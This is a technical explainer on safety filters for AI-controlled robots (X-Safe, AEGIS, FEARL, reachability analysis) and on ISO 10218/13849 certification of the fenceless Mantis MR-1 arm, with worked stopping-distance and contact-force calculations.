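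The shield doesn't cover some dangers because nobody wrote a rule for them. SafeTap's observations have no field for a drop in the floor, so its developers could not express the stair-edge rule without changing the encoding. The observations have no field for people either, so a child and a cardboard box at the same distance produce the same four bits.

Finally, a shield that prevents an accident can also prevent the robot from completing its task. On the slippery floor, the shield blocks the step from cell 3 to cell 4 because the robot might slide over the edge. If the robot's task is to inspect the top step from cell 4, it will stop in cell 3, and the planner may keep sending a command that the shield always rejects. A robot that never moves would satisfy SafeTap's rules about slippery ground, steep slopes and low batteries. The paper does not report how often the shielded robots completed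 a task.

Accepting a small risk can make the task possible again. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a simulation of their delivery drone. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash within the next 20 steps made the drone fly around a building. A shield that allowed a risk of up to 3% or 5% let it take a shorter route between the buildings. The drone also learned faster with this looser shield than with the strict shield or none, but it crashed more often during training than with the strict shield.

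## Filters that check each movement of an arm

SafeTap can compute its answers in advance because its commands and observations are short strings of bits, but an arm's joints can take any angle. Even if angles were rounded to whole degrees, an arm with seven joints, each with a 300-degree range, would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible postures, and the safe ones would change whenever someone moved a box. Shields for arms, often called safety filters, therefore usually work out what is safe while the arm is moving.

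*Any-Body Guard* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents one such filter, X-Safe, which sits between a learned controller, such as a VLA, and the arm's motors. It is designed to prevent collisions on any arm without new training.

### How X-Safe finds a safe region

X-Safe works in configuration space, which has one axis for each joint. For an arm with two joints, this space is a flat map with the shoulder angle along one side and the elbow angle along the other. Each point is a posture, and each movement is a line. A box on the bench becomes a patch containing every posture in which some part of the arm would touch the box.

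With seven joints, the exact shape of such a patch is too complicated to calculate. But a single posture is easy to test. A program puts a simulated copy of the arm into that posture and checks whether anything overlaps. X-Safe repeats this test many times to find a safe region around the arm's current posture:

1. Start with a box that contains every posture the arm could reach in the next step.
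2. Pick 1,024 random postures in the region, add some close to the current and proposed postures, and test them all.
3. If few enough of them collide, accept the region.
4. Otherwise, search from the colliding postures back towards the current one until the arm is clear, cut off everything beyond those points with flat boundaries, and return to step 2.

The region that remains has flat sides and no dents, so a straight movement between any two postures in it never leaves it.

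X-Safe then shortens the proposed movement to fit the safe region, a method called action masking. Let *L* be the longest step the arm may take in the proposed direction, and *S* the distance to the edge of the safe region in that direction. If *S* is smaller than *L*, X-Safe multiplies the movement by *S*/*L*. If *S*/*L* is 0.4, a full-length step shrinks to 40% and ends at the edge. A quarter-length step would have stayed inside, but X-Safe still shortens it to a tenth of the full length. The arm therefore slows down near obstacles. Beaudin and colleagues prefer this to moving only the unsafe actions to the edge, which would often leave the arm right beside an obstacle, where the controller has more trouble getting away.

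If 12 rounds do not produce an acceptable region, X-Safe discards the proposed movement and steers the arm towards the middle of the last region it found, usually away from obstacles. Stopping the arm instead worked badly in simulation, because the arm then stayed stuck.

### What X-Safe proves

The guarantee allows a small share of the region, ε, to contain collisions, and a small chance, δ, that the true share is larger:

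P(colliding share of the region > ε) ≤ δ.

The published settings are ε = 2% and δ = 0.5%. Many controllers plan several movements at once, and for *n* movements the bound on the right grows to *n*δ, which is 4% for eight movements.

This guarantee applies to the region as a whole, not to the posture the arm ends up in. If only 1% of the region collides but all of that lies along one edge, a controller that keeps pushing towards that edge could hit something much more than 1% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover the fallback movements, because X-Safe uses them only when no region has passed the test.

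The proof also requires at least 2 log(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where τ is a setting of the statistical test, here 0.5. If the logarithm is natural, this comes to about 2,120 samples, roughly twice the 1,024 listed in the paper. By the same formula, 1,024 samples would support an ε of about 4%. The measured collision rate was far below both this value and the paper's ε, so the difference affects the strength of the proof more than the practical result.

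### Moving X-Safe to a new arm

For a new arm, X-Safe needs a URDF file that describes the arm's shape and joints, a list of nearby objects with their positions and sizes, and a program that checks for collisions. It needs no demonstrations or retraining.

The filter still requires some manual work. The developers chose a different step limit for each robot, and on one real arm they added a rule that steers the arm inwards when it gets too close to the region's edge. As with other geometric body models, someone also has to update the file when the gripper changes. The filter also does not account for heavy loads.

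### Tests of X-Safe

Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe on three robots. A simulated Franka Panda arm had to move a can from one cluttered bin to another, a simulated two-armed AgileX Aloha had to swap two pots, and a real UFactory xArm7 had to put an object into a bin. The Panda and the xArm7 used diffusion policies, learned controllers that produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. The Aloha used π0, a VLA. On the Panda, the researchers also tested RAIL, an earlier filter that predicts where a simplified model of the arm could go.

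| Robot | Controller | Success | Time steps in collision | Time steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda (simulated) | No filter | 76% | 24.7% | – |
| Panda (simulated) | RAIL | 58% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Panda (simulated) | X-Safe | 70% | 0.02% | 55% |
| Aloha (simulated) | No filter | 43.8% | 1.2% | – |
| Aloha (simulated) | X-Safe | 0% | 0% | 20.1% |
| xArm7 (real) | No filter, no obstacle | 100% | – | – |
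| xArm7 (real) | X-Safe, virtual obstacle | 80% | 0% | 84.5% |

The Panda results are the strongest. X-Safe almost eliminated collisions, and success fell from 76% to 70%, a difference of only three runs in 50. The comparison with RAIL is less certain, because RAIL's developers had reported no collisions on the same task. Beaudin and colleagues ran RAIL's published code and could not tell whether the collisions they saw came from a bug or the method.

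On the Aloha, the filter prevented every collision, but the robot never finished the task. It usually grasped a pot and then got stuck. This is probably because π0 learned from demonstrations, and each correction by the filter moves the arm to a position slightly different from any in those demonstrations. π0's next command is then a little worse, and the errors add up.

The xArm7 results come from only five runs with the filter and five without. The obstacle existed only in the simulated copy of the scene, because the diffusion policy did not work with a real one. When the researchers put a real box in the way and switched the filter off, all five runs failed, and in two of them the arm didn't pick up the object. In a separate demonstration, a person steered the arm remotely and tried to hit real boxes with it, and X-Safe stopped the arm or moved it away.

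X-Safe is also slow. On the real arm, it took 0.2 seconds per action on average and 0.54 seconds at worst. It was slowest close to obstacles, where it needed more rounds to find a safe region. The average task time rose from 38 to 169 seconds, partly because the developers had lowered the step limit to allow for the computing time. The filter assumes that objects stay still between checks, so its guarantee does not cover a person's moving hand.

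### Control barrier functions

The main alternative replaces the search for a safe region with a formula. A designer chooses a quantity *h* that must stay at or above zero, such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. The filter then limits how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

If *h* meets this condition everywhere the designer claims it does, it is called a control barrier function. The designer also chooses α, which sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, a gripper 10 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 2 centimetres the maximum speed is 0.2 metres per second, and at zero distance the gripper may not move any closer.

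When a proposed movement breaks the condition, a small optimisation finds the nearest movement *u* that meets it:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

Suppose the gripper is 2 centimetres from a jug, and the controller commands a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards it and 0.3 sideways. The nearest permitted movement cuts the forward speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the gripper slides past the jug. A filter that preserves the direction, as X-Safe does, would also have to cut the sideways speed to 0.12.

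*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter to the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. In its system, AEGIS, a vision-language model uses the instruction and camera images to name the single most critical obstacle, for example a red milk carton. A second model finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS fits an ellipsoid around those points and another around the gripper, and uses the distance between the two as *h*. The optimisation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

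Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs on tabletop tasks with an extra object near the target or in the arm's path. AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot without AEGIS often knocked something over and then couldn't reach its target. But on the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers note that avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA may then behave erratically.

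AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet nearly a third of the runs included a collision. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the second model misplaced it. To remove stray readings, AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, some of which may belong to the obstacle. The formula also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to these causes and not to the optimisation. They also ran AEGIS on a real Panda arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unprotected VLA hit, but the paper gives no success or collision rates for those tests.

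### Why stopping distance matters

AEGIS models only the gripper's position and assumes that the gripper reaches any commanded speed instantly. X-Safe also models only positions. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) warns that safety is easy to demonstrate with such a model, because the modelled robot can always stop instantly.

Kim tested this in simulation with ten randomly placed obstacles. Checking that the next position was clear prevented every collision for a three-jointed arm without inertia. For a disc-shaped robot with inertia, a similar check that looked two steps ahead failed in 87–93% of trials, because the robot was often moving too fast to stop when an obstacle came within the check's range. Ignoring inertia may be accurate enough for a slow arm with a good motor controller, but it becomes a poor approximation when an arm moves fast or carries a heavy load.

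To account for inertia, *h* has to include speed. Suppose a robot is moving at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d* and can brake at *a*. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), so a suitable choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

With *d* = 1 metre and *a* = 2 m/s², *h* reaches zero at *v* = √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second, the highest safe speed. If the robot brakes fully from that speed, *d* and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays at zero and the robot stops just short of the obstacle.

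A real robot also needs time to react. If it travels at full speed for 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, the condition becomes

*d* − 0.2*v* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0,

and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.64 metres per second. With a delay of 0.54 seconds, the longest that X-Safe took for one action, it would be about 1.19. The separation distance that safety standards require between robots and people adds up similar terms.

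The guarantee also depends on the value of *a*. Suppose the filter assumes 2 m/s² and allows 2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, but the robot brakes less strongly because it carries a heavy load or its brakes have worn. Even without any delay, the robot then hits the obstacle:

| Real braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Speed at the obstacle (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
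| 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

If the robot's real deceleration is just 10% lower than assumed, the robot hits at almost a third of its original speed. The impact speed is *v*√(1 − *a*_real/*a*_assumed), which rises steeply even for small errors.

The condition on d*h*/d*t* can protect the robot only if the robot can actually make a movement that satisfies it. At 2 metres per second and with actual braking of 1.8 m/s², no such movement exists, because *h* falls below zero even under full braking. Kim therefore calls such a formula a candidate until someone shows that a permitted movement exists in every state the designer claims is safe. Kim thinks many papers skip this step.

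The choice of α matters for the same reason. When Kim gave the robot with inertia a cautious setting that made it slow down early, it had no collisions in 100 trials. With the most aggressive setting, which let it approach obstacles quickly, it collided in up to 82% of trials. Kim adds that the absence of collisions does not prove the cautious setting safe. For braking, a developer can use the lowest deceleration the robot might have with its heaviest load and worn brakes. If that were 1.5 m/s², the highest speed at 1 metre without a delay would be 1.73 m/s. The robot would have to move more slowly, but the guarantee would still hold when it is heavily loaded.

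### Checking everywhere the robot could go

Reachability analysis checks a plan several steps ahead. It calculates a region that contains every position the robot could reach while following the plan, even with errors from noise and imperfect control. If that region touches no obstacle, the plan is safe.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) applied this to small wheeled robots that GPT-4o steered directly. They had no exact model of how the robots moved, so they recorded 600 steps of driving in empty space and calculated the regions from that data. When a region overlapped an obstacle, the filter adjusted the plan until the overlap was gone. If that failed, the robot returned to its previous safe plan. Every safe plan had to end with a stop, so the robot always had a safe option.

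In the reported tests, a simulated TurtleBot3 had no collisions, and a real JetRacer, a small model car, reached its goal without hitting anything. The filter let the TurtleBot3 come within 0.1 metres of obstacles, compared with 0.5 metres for a filter that looked only one step ahead. Looking farther ahead took more time, from 0.04 seconds for three steps and three obstacles to 0.22 seconds for ten steps and five obstacles.

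The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that the recorded driving covers the robot's present behaviour. If someone put a heavy box on the robot after the recording, its real stopping distance could extend beyond the calculated region, as in the example with overestimated brakes.

### FEARL verifies only the last part of the controller

All the filters so far correct a large model's output. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), which instead gives the final decision to a network small enough to analyse mathematically.

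FEARL has two parts, a Controller and a Safety module. The Controller is a large model that summarises camera images and instructions as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The Safety module uses the context and readings from simple safety sensors to choose the robot's action. In one version, the Controller is a VLA with about 256 million parameters, and the Safety module has around 2,000.

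The rules refer only to the safety sensors. In the indoor tests, the sensor was a lidar that measured distances in 11 directions across the front of the robot. One rule forbids driving forward if the three central readings are all below 0.2 metres. A verification program then looks for parts of the Safety module's input space where the module obeys every rule, whatever the context. In those parts, the robot cannot break a rule even if the Controller completely misreads the scene.

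Corsi and colleagues call these parts the certified region, although no outside body has certified them. The formal guarantee allows for a small error, since the program aims for 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the region. The analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, but developers need to run it only once, before the robot starts work.

While the robot runs, actions inside the certified region go straight through. Outside it, a shield checks each action and replaces any that break a rule. The size of the region therefore helps to predict how often the shield will be needed:

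share of steps outside the region ≤ *c* × uncertified share of the input space.

Here *c* measures how unevenly the robot's time is spread over possible inputs. If the robot encountered all inputs equally often, *c* would be 1, and a region covering 79% of the space would leave at most 21% of steps for the shield to check. But real robots encounter some situations much more often than others. With *c* = 5, the limit would exceed 100% and be uninformative. The shield replaces only the unsafe actions among those it checks, so the number of replacements can be much smaller than the limit.

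FEARL's simulated tests covered a simple two-dimensional game, indoor navigation with a wheeled Stretch 2 and outdoor navigation with a four-legged Unitree Go2:

| Test | Certified share of inputs | Success without → with shield | Rule violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
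| Indoor, VLA as Controller | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The certified share poorly predicted which version would need the shield most. Indoors, the VLA version had the larger certified region but needed about nine times as many replacements, presumably because it spent more time in the uncertified part or proposed more unsafe actions there. Its success rate also fell by almost 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An indoor run can last 500 steps, which at that rate means five or six replacements, and a few at the wrong moment may make the robot miss its goal.

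Corsi and colleagues also tried a version of the indoor system on a real Stretch 2 without retraining it. Over 18 runs, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none with it. By the formula for harmless trials used earlier, 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

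The sensor processing has some weak points. If the lidar gets no reading in one direction, as might happen with a glass door, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, which means free space. The software also averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second, so a sudden obstacle does not show up fully at once. The rule for driving forward, read literally, applies only when three neighbouring readings are all short. At 0.2 metres, an obstacle would have to be about 12 centimetres wide to cover all three, so a chair leg might not trigger the rule.

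FEARL has not yet controlled an arm. Its approach could work on one if a few sensor readings, such as joint angles and distances to nearby objects, were enough to express the rules. But the verification would have to cover every combination of those readings, and any part of a moving arm can hit something.

### Dangerous movements without a collision, and useful ones with contact

A robot can hand a knife to a toddler slowly, smoothly and without touching anything on the way. X-Safe would classify every posture as safe, and the distance in AEGIS's formula would never reach zero. Corsi and colleagues give the milder example of a glass placed too close to the edge of a table, a hazard that FEARL's sensors cannot detect. Beaudin and colleagues mention liquid spilled over electronics. Preventing such accidents requires rules about meaning and context, like those that RoboGuard applies to plans.

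Some of these rules can become limits on movement, such as the larger distance between a hot pan and a child in the earlier example. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Brunke and colleagues have used control barrier functions for constraints based on what objects are as well as where they are. Such a filter would depend on perception at least as much as AEGIS does.

Many useful tasks also require contact, which a collision filter is designed to prevent. A gripper has to touch a pan to pick it up, so the developer has to exempt the pan from the collision check. AEGIS does this by protecting only the one obstacle that its vision-language model identifies. Once an object is exempt, the filter no longer limits how fast the gripper may hit it or how hard it may squeeze. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* finds that formal methods offer little support for long tasks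 with a lot of contact, where excessive force or a jammed part can cause damage. A robot wiping a window has to press hard enough to clean the glass without breaking it, which requires a limit on force. Neither X-Safe nor AEGIS includes force in its calculations.

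## Certifying a fast robot arm that works without a fence

A proof that a filter prevents collisions holds only if the robot's computer, sensors and motors work. Cables can snap and brakes can wear out, so makers of industrial robots also have to show that the robots' safety functions rarely fail. The Mantis MR-1 is a demanding case because Mantis Robotics designed it to move at full industrial speed near people without a fence.

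According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the arm carries up to 5 kg, reaches 0.9 metres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Its built-in sensors detect moving objects within range, and its SafetyCore system adjusts the arm's speed. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the safety certification. Mantis describes the MR-1 as the first fast, fenceless industrial arm to receive it.

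*Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* (Leonida, 2026) reports that the MR-1's first joint turns at up to 370 degrees per second, about three times as fast as a similar ABB arm's. With the arm fully stretched, that joint alone would move the end of the arm at about 5.8 metres per second. Several joints have to move together for it to reach 10 metres per second.

### What the certificate covers

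ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, meaning the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. Part 2 covers the "robot application" (ISO, 2025), which also includes the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. A more general standard, ISO 13849-1, covers the safety-related parts of control systems in any kind of machine.

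SGS Fimko certified the MR-1 to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis doesn't mention ISO 10218-2, and no certifier could assess a bare arm against it, because the arm has no gripper, workpiece or task yet. ISO therefore treats an industrial robot as partly completed machinery. The legal definition of this term, quoted in Malm's (2017) report for the Finnish research centre VTT, is an assembly that is almost a machine but cannot perform a specific application by itself.

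The work is divided roughly as follows:

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the arm stop reliably when a safety function triggers? | Manufacturer and certifier |
| How long does the arm take to stop? | Manufacturer, by a prescribed measurement |
| How close may a person come at each speed? | Installer |
| Can the gripper or workpiece cut, burn or crush someone? | Installer |
| Can the arm pin someone against a table or wall? | Installer |
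| Is the task itself safe? | Installer |

The installer may be a specialist firm, called an integrator, or the factory that bought the arm. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Roberta Nelson Shea (2025) warns that many buyers who assemble their own equipment don't realise that Part 2 applies to them. She leads the ISO working group that revised the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Mantis's description of the MR-1 as "safe-out-of-the-box" can only be true of the arm's own functions.

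Mantis also doesn't name the edition of ISO 10218-1 that SGS Fimko used. It may have been the 2011 edition, which Nelson Shea expects to remain in force until about spring 2027. That edition required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. Mantis counts 47 safety functions in the MR-1, compared with 17 in the most common robots, but the announcement doesn't list them, and manufacturers may count differently.

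MiR's *Safety functions overview* is an example of such a list. It gives the trigger, the robot's reaction and the rate of dangerous failures for each safety function of MiR's mobile robots. ISO 10218-1 requires a robot's handbook to cover functional safety, so an installer should look in the MR-1's handbook for the equivalent list.

### The route to a certificate

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, as described earlier. The hazards of a fast arm include a blow to the head and a hand trapped between two moving links. For hazards the design can't remove, the designers choose safety functions, such as limiting the arm's speed or stopping it when someone comes too close.

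Each function then needs a required performance level. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain how to find it with a decision tree from ISO 13849-1, which asks three questions:

- Could the injury be serious and permanent?
- Are people exposed to the hazard often or for long periods?
- Could they avoid the injury once the danger arises?

An arm moving at 10 metres per second can injure someone seriously, and nobody could dodge it. So the tree requires PL d if people are rarely near the arm, and PL e, the highest level, if they often are. The MR-1's safety functions have PL d, which looks one level too low for an arm that shares its workspace with people.

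But ISO 10218 sets its own levels for robots, which take precedence over those in a general standard. The 2011 edition required PL d for a robot's safety functions but allowed a different level if a risk assessment of the robot and its intended application justified it. An installer who expects people beside the arm all day should check whether PL d is enough.

A guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI sets out the remaining steps. The designers build the hardware and write the software, then verify that each function achieves at least its required level. They validate the result by analysis and testing, and prepare technical documents and instructions for users.

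SGS's *Test Report EN ISO 10218-1* (2020) is an example of a certifier's work. It covers the DOBOT CR5, an arm from a Chinese manufacturer, under the 2011 edition of the standard. Between March and June 2020, SGS examined a sample robot and the manufacturer's technical file and marked each requirement as pass, fail or not applicable. Some entries just refer to other test reports. The results apply only to the sample tested.

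One requirement in that report is that, in automatic operation, the robot carries out its task program with its safeguards working. The CR5 met this requirement. The requirement doesn't cover whether the program itself is sensible, so the arm could have passed while running a dangerous program, such as one that swings a knife.

### Redundancy and fault detection

SGS also checked that a single fault in the CR5's control system could not disable a safety function. Where reasonably practicable, the system must detect the fault no later than the next time the function is needed. The robot must then stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. These requirements belong to category 3 of ISO 13849-1, and engineers usually meet them with two separate channels, either of which can stop the arm.

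A simplified calculation shows why a second channel needs fault detection. Let λ be the rate at which each channel fails dangerously and *T* the time between checks. The arm loses its protection if both channels fail between two checks, which happens at a rate of about λ²*T*. A single event, such as a power surge, can also disable both at once. If this accounts for 2% of failures, then

rate of losing the function ≈ λ²*T* + 0.02λ.

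Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour). One channel alone would fail at least ten times too often for PL d. With two channels and a check every 8 hours, the rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets PL d. If nobody checks for two years, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high. The standard's own models are more detailed but depend on the same factors.

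The calculation has to cover the whole chain, from the sensor to the brake, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out for a legged robot. The robot's developers chose components suitable for PL e, but they don't claim that the complete robot reaches that level or that they have a validated failure rate for its part of the chain.

### What performance level d means

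PL d means that a safety function fails dangerously, on average, at least once per ten million hours but less than once per million hours. A robot running continuously would lose the function about once every 114 to 1,140 years. A failed stop injures someone only if a person is in the way, so this failure rate is not an accident rate.

The rate also applies to each function separately. If 47 functions failed independently at the worst rate that PL d permits, one of them would fail dangerously about every 2.4 years of continuous running. The functions probably share many parts, so this overstates the problem, but adding functions does not by itself make a robot more reliable.

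A test score for an AI model, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2's 93.0% on the proximity test, is not a failure rate per hour, which also depends on how often people approach the robot. Even if a model missed only one approach in 1,000, ten approaches an hour would produce 0.01 misses per hour, 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

Testing could in principle show that a model is good enough, but ruling out a failure rate above one in a million per hour with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a failure, by the formula for harmless trials used earlier. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years.

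Hardware and AI models also fail differently. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or sensor will fail from data on many similar parts, and two separate parts rarely fail at once. But a model that misses a person in dark clothing may do so every time the light is poor, and so may a second copy of it. The term λ²*T* doesn't apply, because it is valid only if the two channels fail independently. The model's failure rate could also change if the robot moved to a darker building.

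It isn't clear how much AI the MR-1's safety functions contain. In June, Mantis Robotics (2026) described its robots as running on "certified physical AI", but its earlier announcement described object detection based on range. A robot that slows down for anything too close does not need to recognise a person, so ordinary software could be enough. By contrast, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep-learning models to locate people and sets the robot's permitted speed based on the result. If such a model failed to detect someone, the arm could move too fast even with every component working.

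### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard now divides robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała, a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. According to the automation company IDEC, robots above these limits belong to Class II, which includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements. The MR-1's top speed is 40 times the Class I speed limit.

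The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a speed limit can defeat a safety function without breaking any hardware. In February 2026, SGS confirmed that another DOBOT series, the CR 30H, met these requirements (SGS, *DOBOT CR 30H Series achieves ISO 10218 cybersecurity compliance*, 2026). SGS's checks included access control and software updates, but the finding covers only the cybersecurity part of the standard.

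Before the revision, the detailed rules for robots working near people were in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. ISO moved most of them into Part 2 because working safely with people depends on the whole application. For the same reason, the new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot" and describes only applications as collaborative.

John Jakomin of the robot company Slip Robotics called this change of wording an "overdue correction" in an interview with Manufacturing Dive. To use ISO's examples, the same arm may be safe beside a person while it packs large, harmless boxes of paper tissues but not while it handles small, hot metal bolts. A buyer can't tell from the label "collaborative robot" which of these jobs the arm may do.

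ISO 10218 is also limited to industrial workplaces, where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has no general access. Part 2 leaves out the hazards of moving the robot on a mobile platform. Mantis hopes to bring its technology to shops and eventually homes. In June 2026 it introduced the MR-X, a two-armed robot that can lift up to 70 pounds (32 kg) and ride on a mobile base. The MR-1's certificate does not cover the heavier MR-X or use in shops or homes.

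### Keeping people at a distance

ISO 10218 provides two main ways for a moving robot to share a space with people. Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing or stopping the robot as someone approaches. The distance between them must never fall below the protective separation distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives in the form used by ISO/TS 15066:

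*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r.

- *S*_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- *S*_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- *S*_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, that gets closer before the sensors detect it.
- *Z*_d and *Z*_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

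*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the first three terms with speeds and times. If the person approaches at speed *v*_h and the robot at *v*_r, and the robot takes *t*_r to react and *t*_s to brake evenly to a stop, then

*S*_h = *v*_h(*t*_r + *t*_s), *S*_r = *v*_r*t*_r and *S*_s = ½*v*_r*t*_s.

The factor of one half is there because the robot's average speed during even braking is half its starting speed.

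As an illustration, take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption if the robot doesn't measure walking speed. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, and the margins *C*, *Z*_d and *Z*_r add up to 0.2 metres:

| Term | Robot at 2 m/s | Robot at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.20 m | 1.00 m |
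| Robot's movement while braking | 0.30 m | 1.50 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.34 m | 3.34 m |

The second column is optimistic, because stopping from 10 metres per second in 0.3 seconds takes five times the deceleration in the first column, or about 3.4 times that of gravity. At the first column's deceleration, the robot would need 1.5 seconds to stop, and the separation distance would grow to about 11.3 metres. Mantis's announcement gives neither the MR-1's stopping time nor the range of its sensors, and an installer would need both.

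A robot bolted to the floor doesn't necessarily need that much space, because its arm can't travel farther than its reach. In this example, a person can walk 0.64 metres before the robot stops. Adding the 0.2-metre margin gives 0.84 metres, so if the robot starts to react when the person is still that far outside its reach, the two can't meet. For an arm with a reach of 0.9 metres, that is 1.74 metres from the base, plus the length of the gripper and whatever it holds. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains, is based on similar reasoning.

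The inputs can affect the required separation more than the formula does. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same walking speed for a UR10e arm, but a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. With those values, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs a separation of 2.87 metres, more than twice the figure in the table.

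Inconsistent inputs can also make the distance look too small. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for the same type of arm at 5 metres per second, excluding sensor-dependent margins. The calculation assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 50 millimetres. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise the distance to 0.436 metres.

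A robot that must keep a large distance from people is less productive, because it slows down or stops whenever someone walks past. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, an arm with a standard monitoring system ran at an average of 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. With a filter that let it move around the person, the arm completed 994 rounds in the same time, but it strayed far from its planned path and could have hit something else.

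In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used cameras to record where people walked around two working robots. For one of them, the results supported reducing the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. With a smaller zone, the robot may have to move more slowly, but passers-by interrupt it less often. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two installations. The cameras only supplied data for a proposed zone configuration, which a safety engineer had to review, so an error in the camera software could not disable the existing safeguards.

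### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting, the other method, allows contact but keeps it mild. ISO 10218-2 includes limits for different parts of the body. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute, gives three of the pain thresholds for a collision that doesn't trap the person: 220 newtons for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee. The limits are lower if the robot pins a body part against something.

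The permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape as well as these limits, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. A simple model treats the body as a spring. If *k* is the spring's stiffness, and *m*_r and *m*_h are the masses of the moving robot parts and the person, a collision at speed *v* produces a peak force of

*F* = *v*√(μ*k*), where μ = *m*_r*m*_h / (*m*_r + *m*_h).

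Suppose that the moving parts of an arm have an effective mass of 10 kg and hit the abdomen of a person with an effective mass of 40 kg. If the abdomen's stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, the contact force reaches the limit of 220 newtons when the arm is moving at 0.78 metres per second. A load of 5 kg lowers that speed to 0.67 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the unloaded arm would produce about 2,800 newtons, almost 13 times the limit. An arm as fast as the MR-1 therefore has to slow down a great deal before it touches a person.

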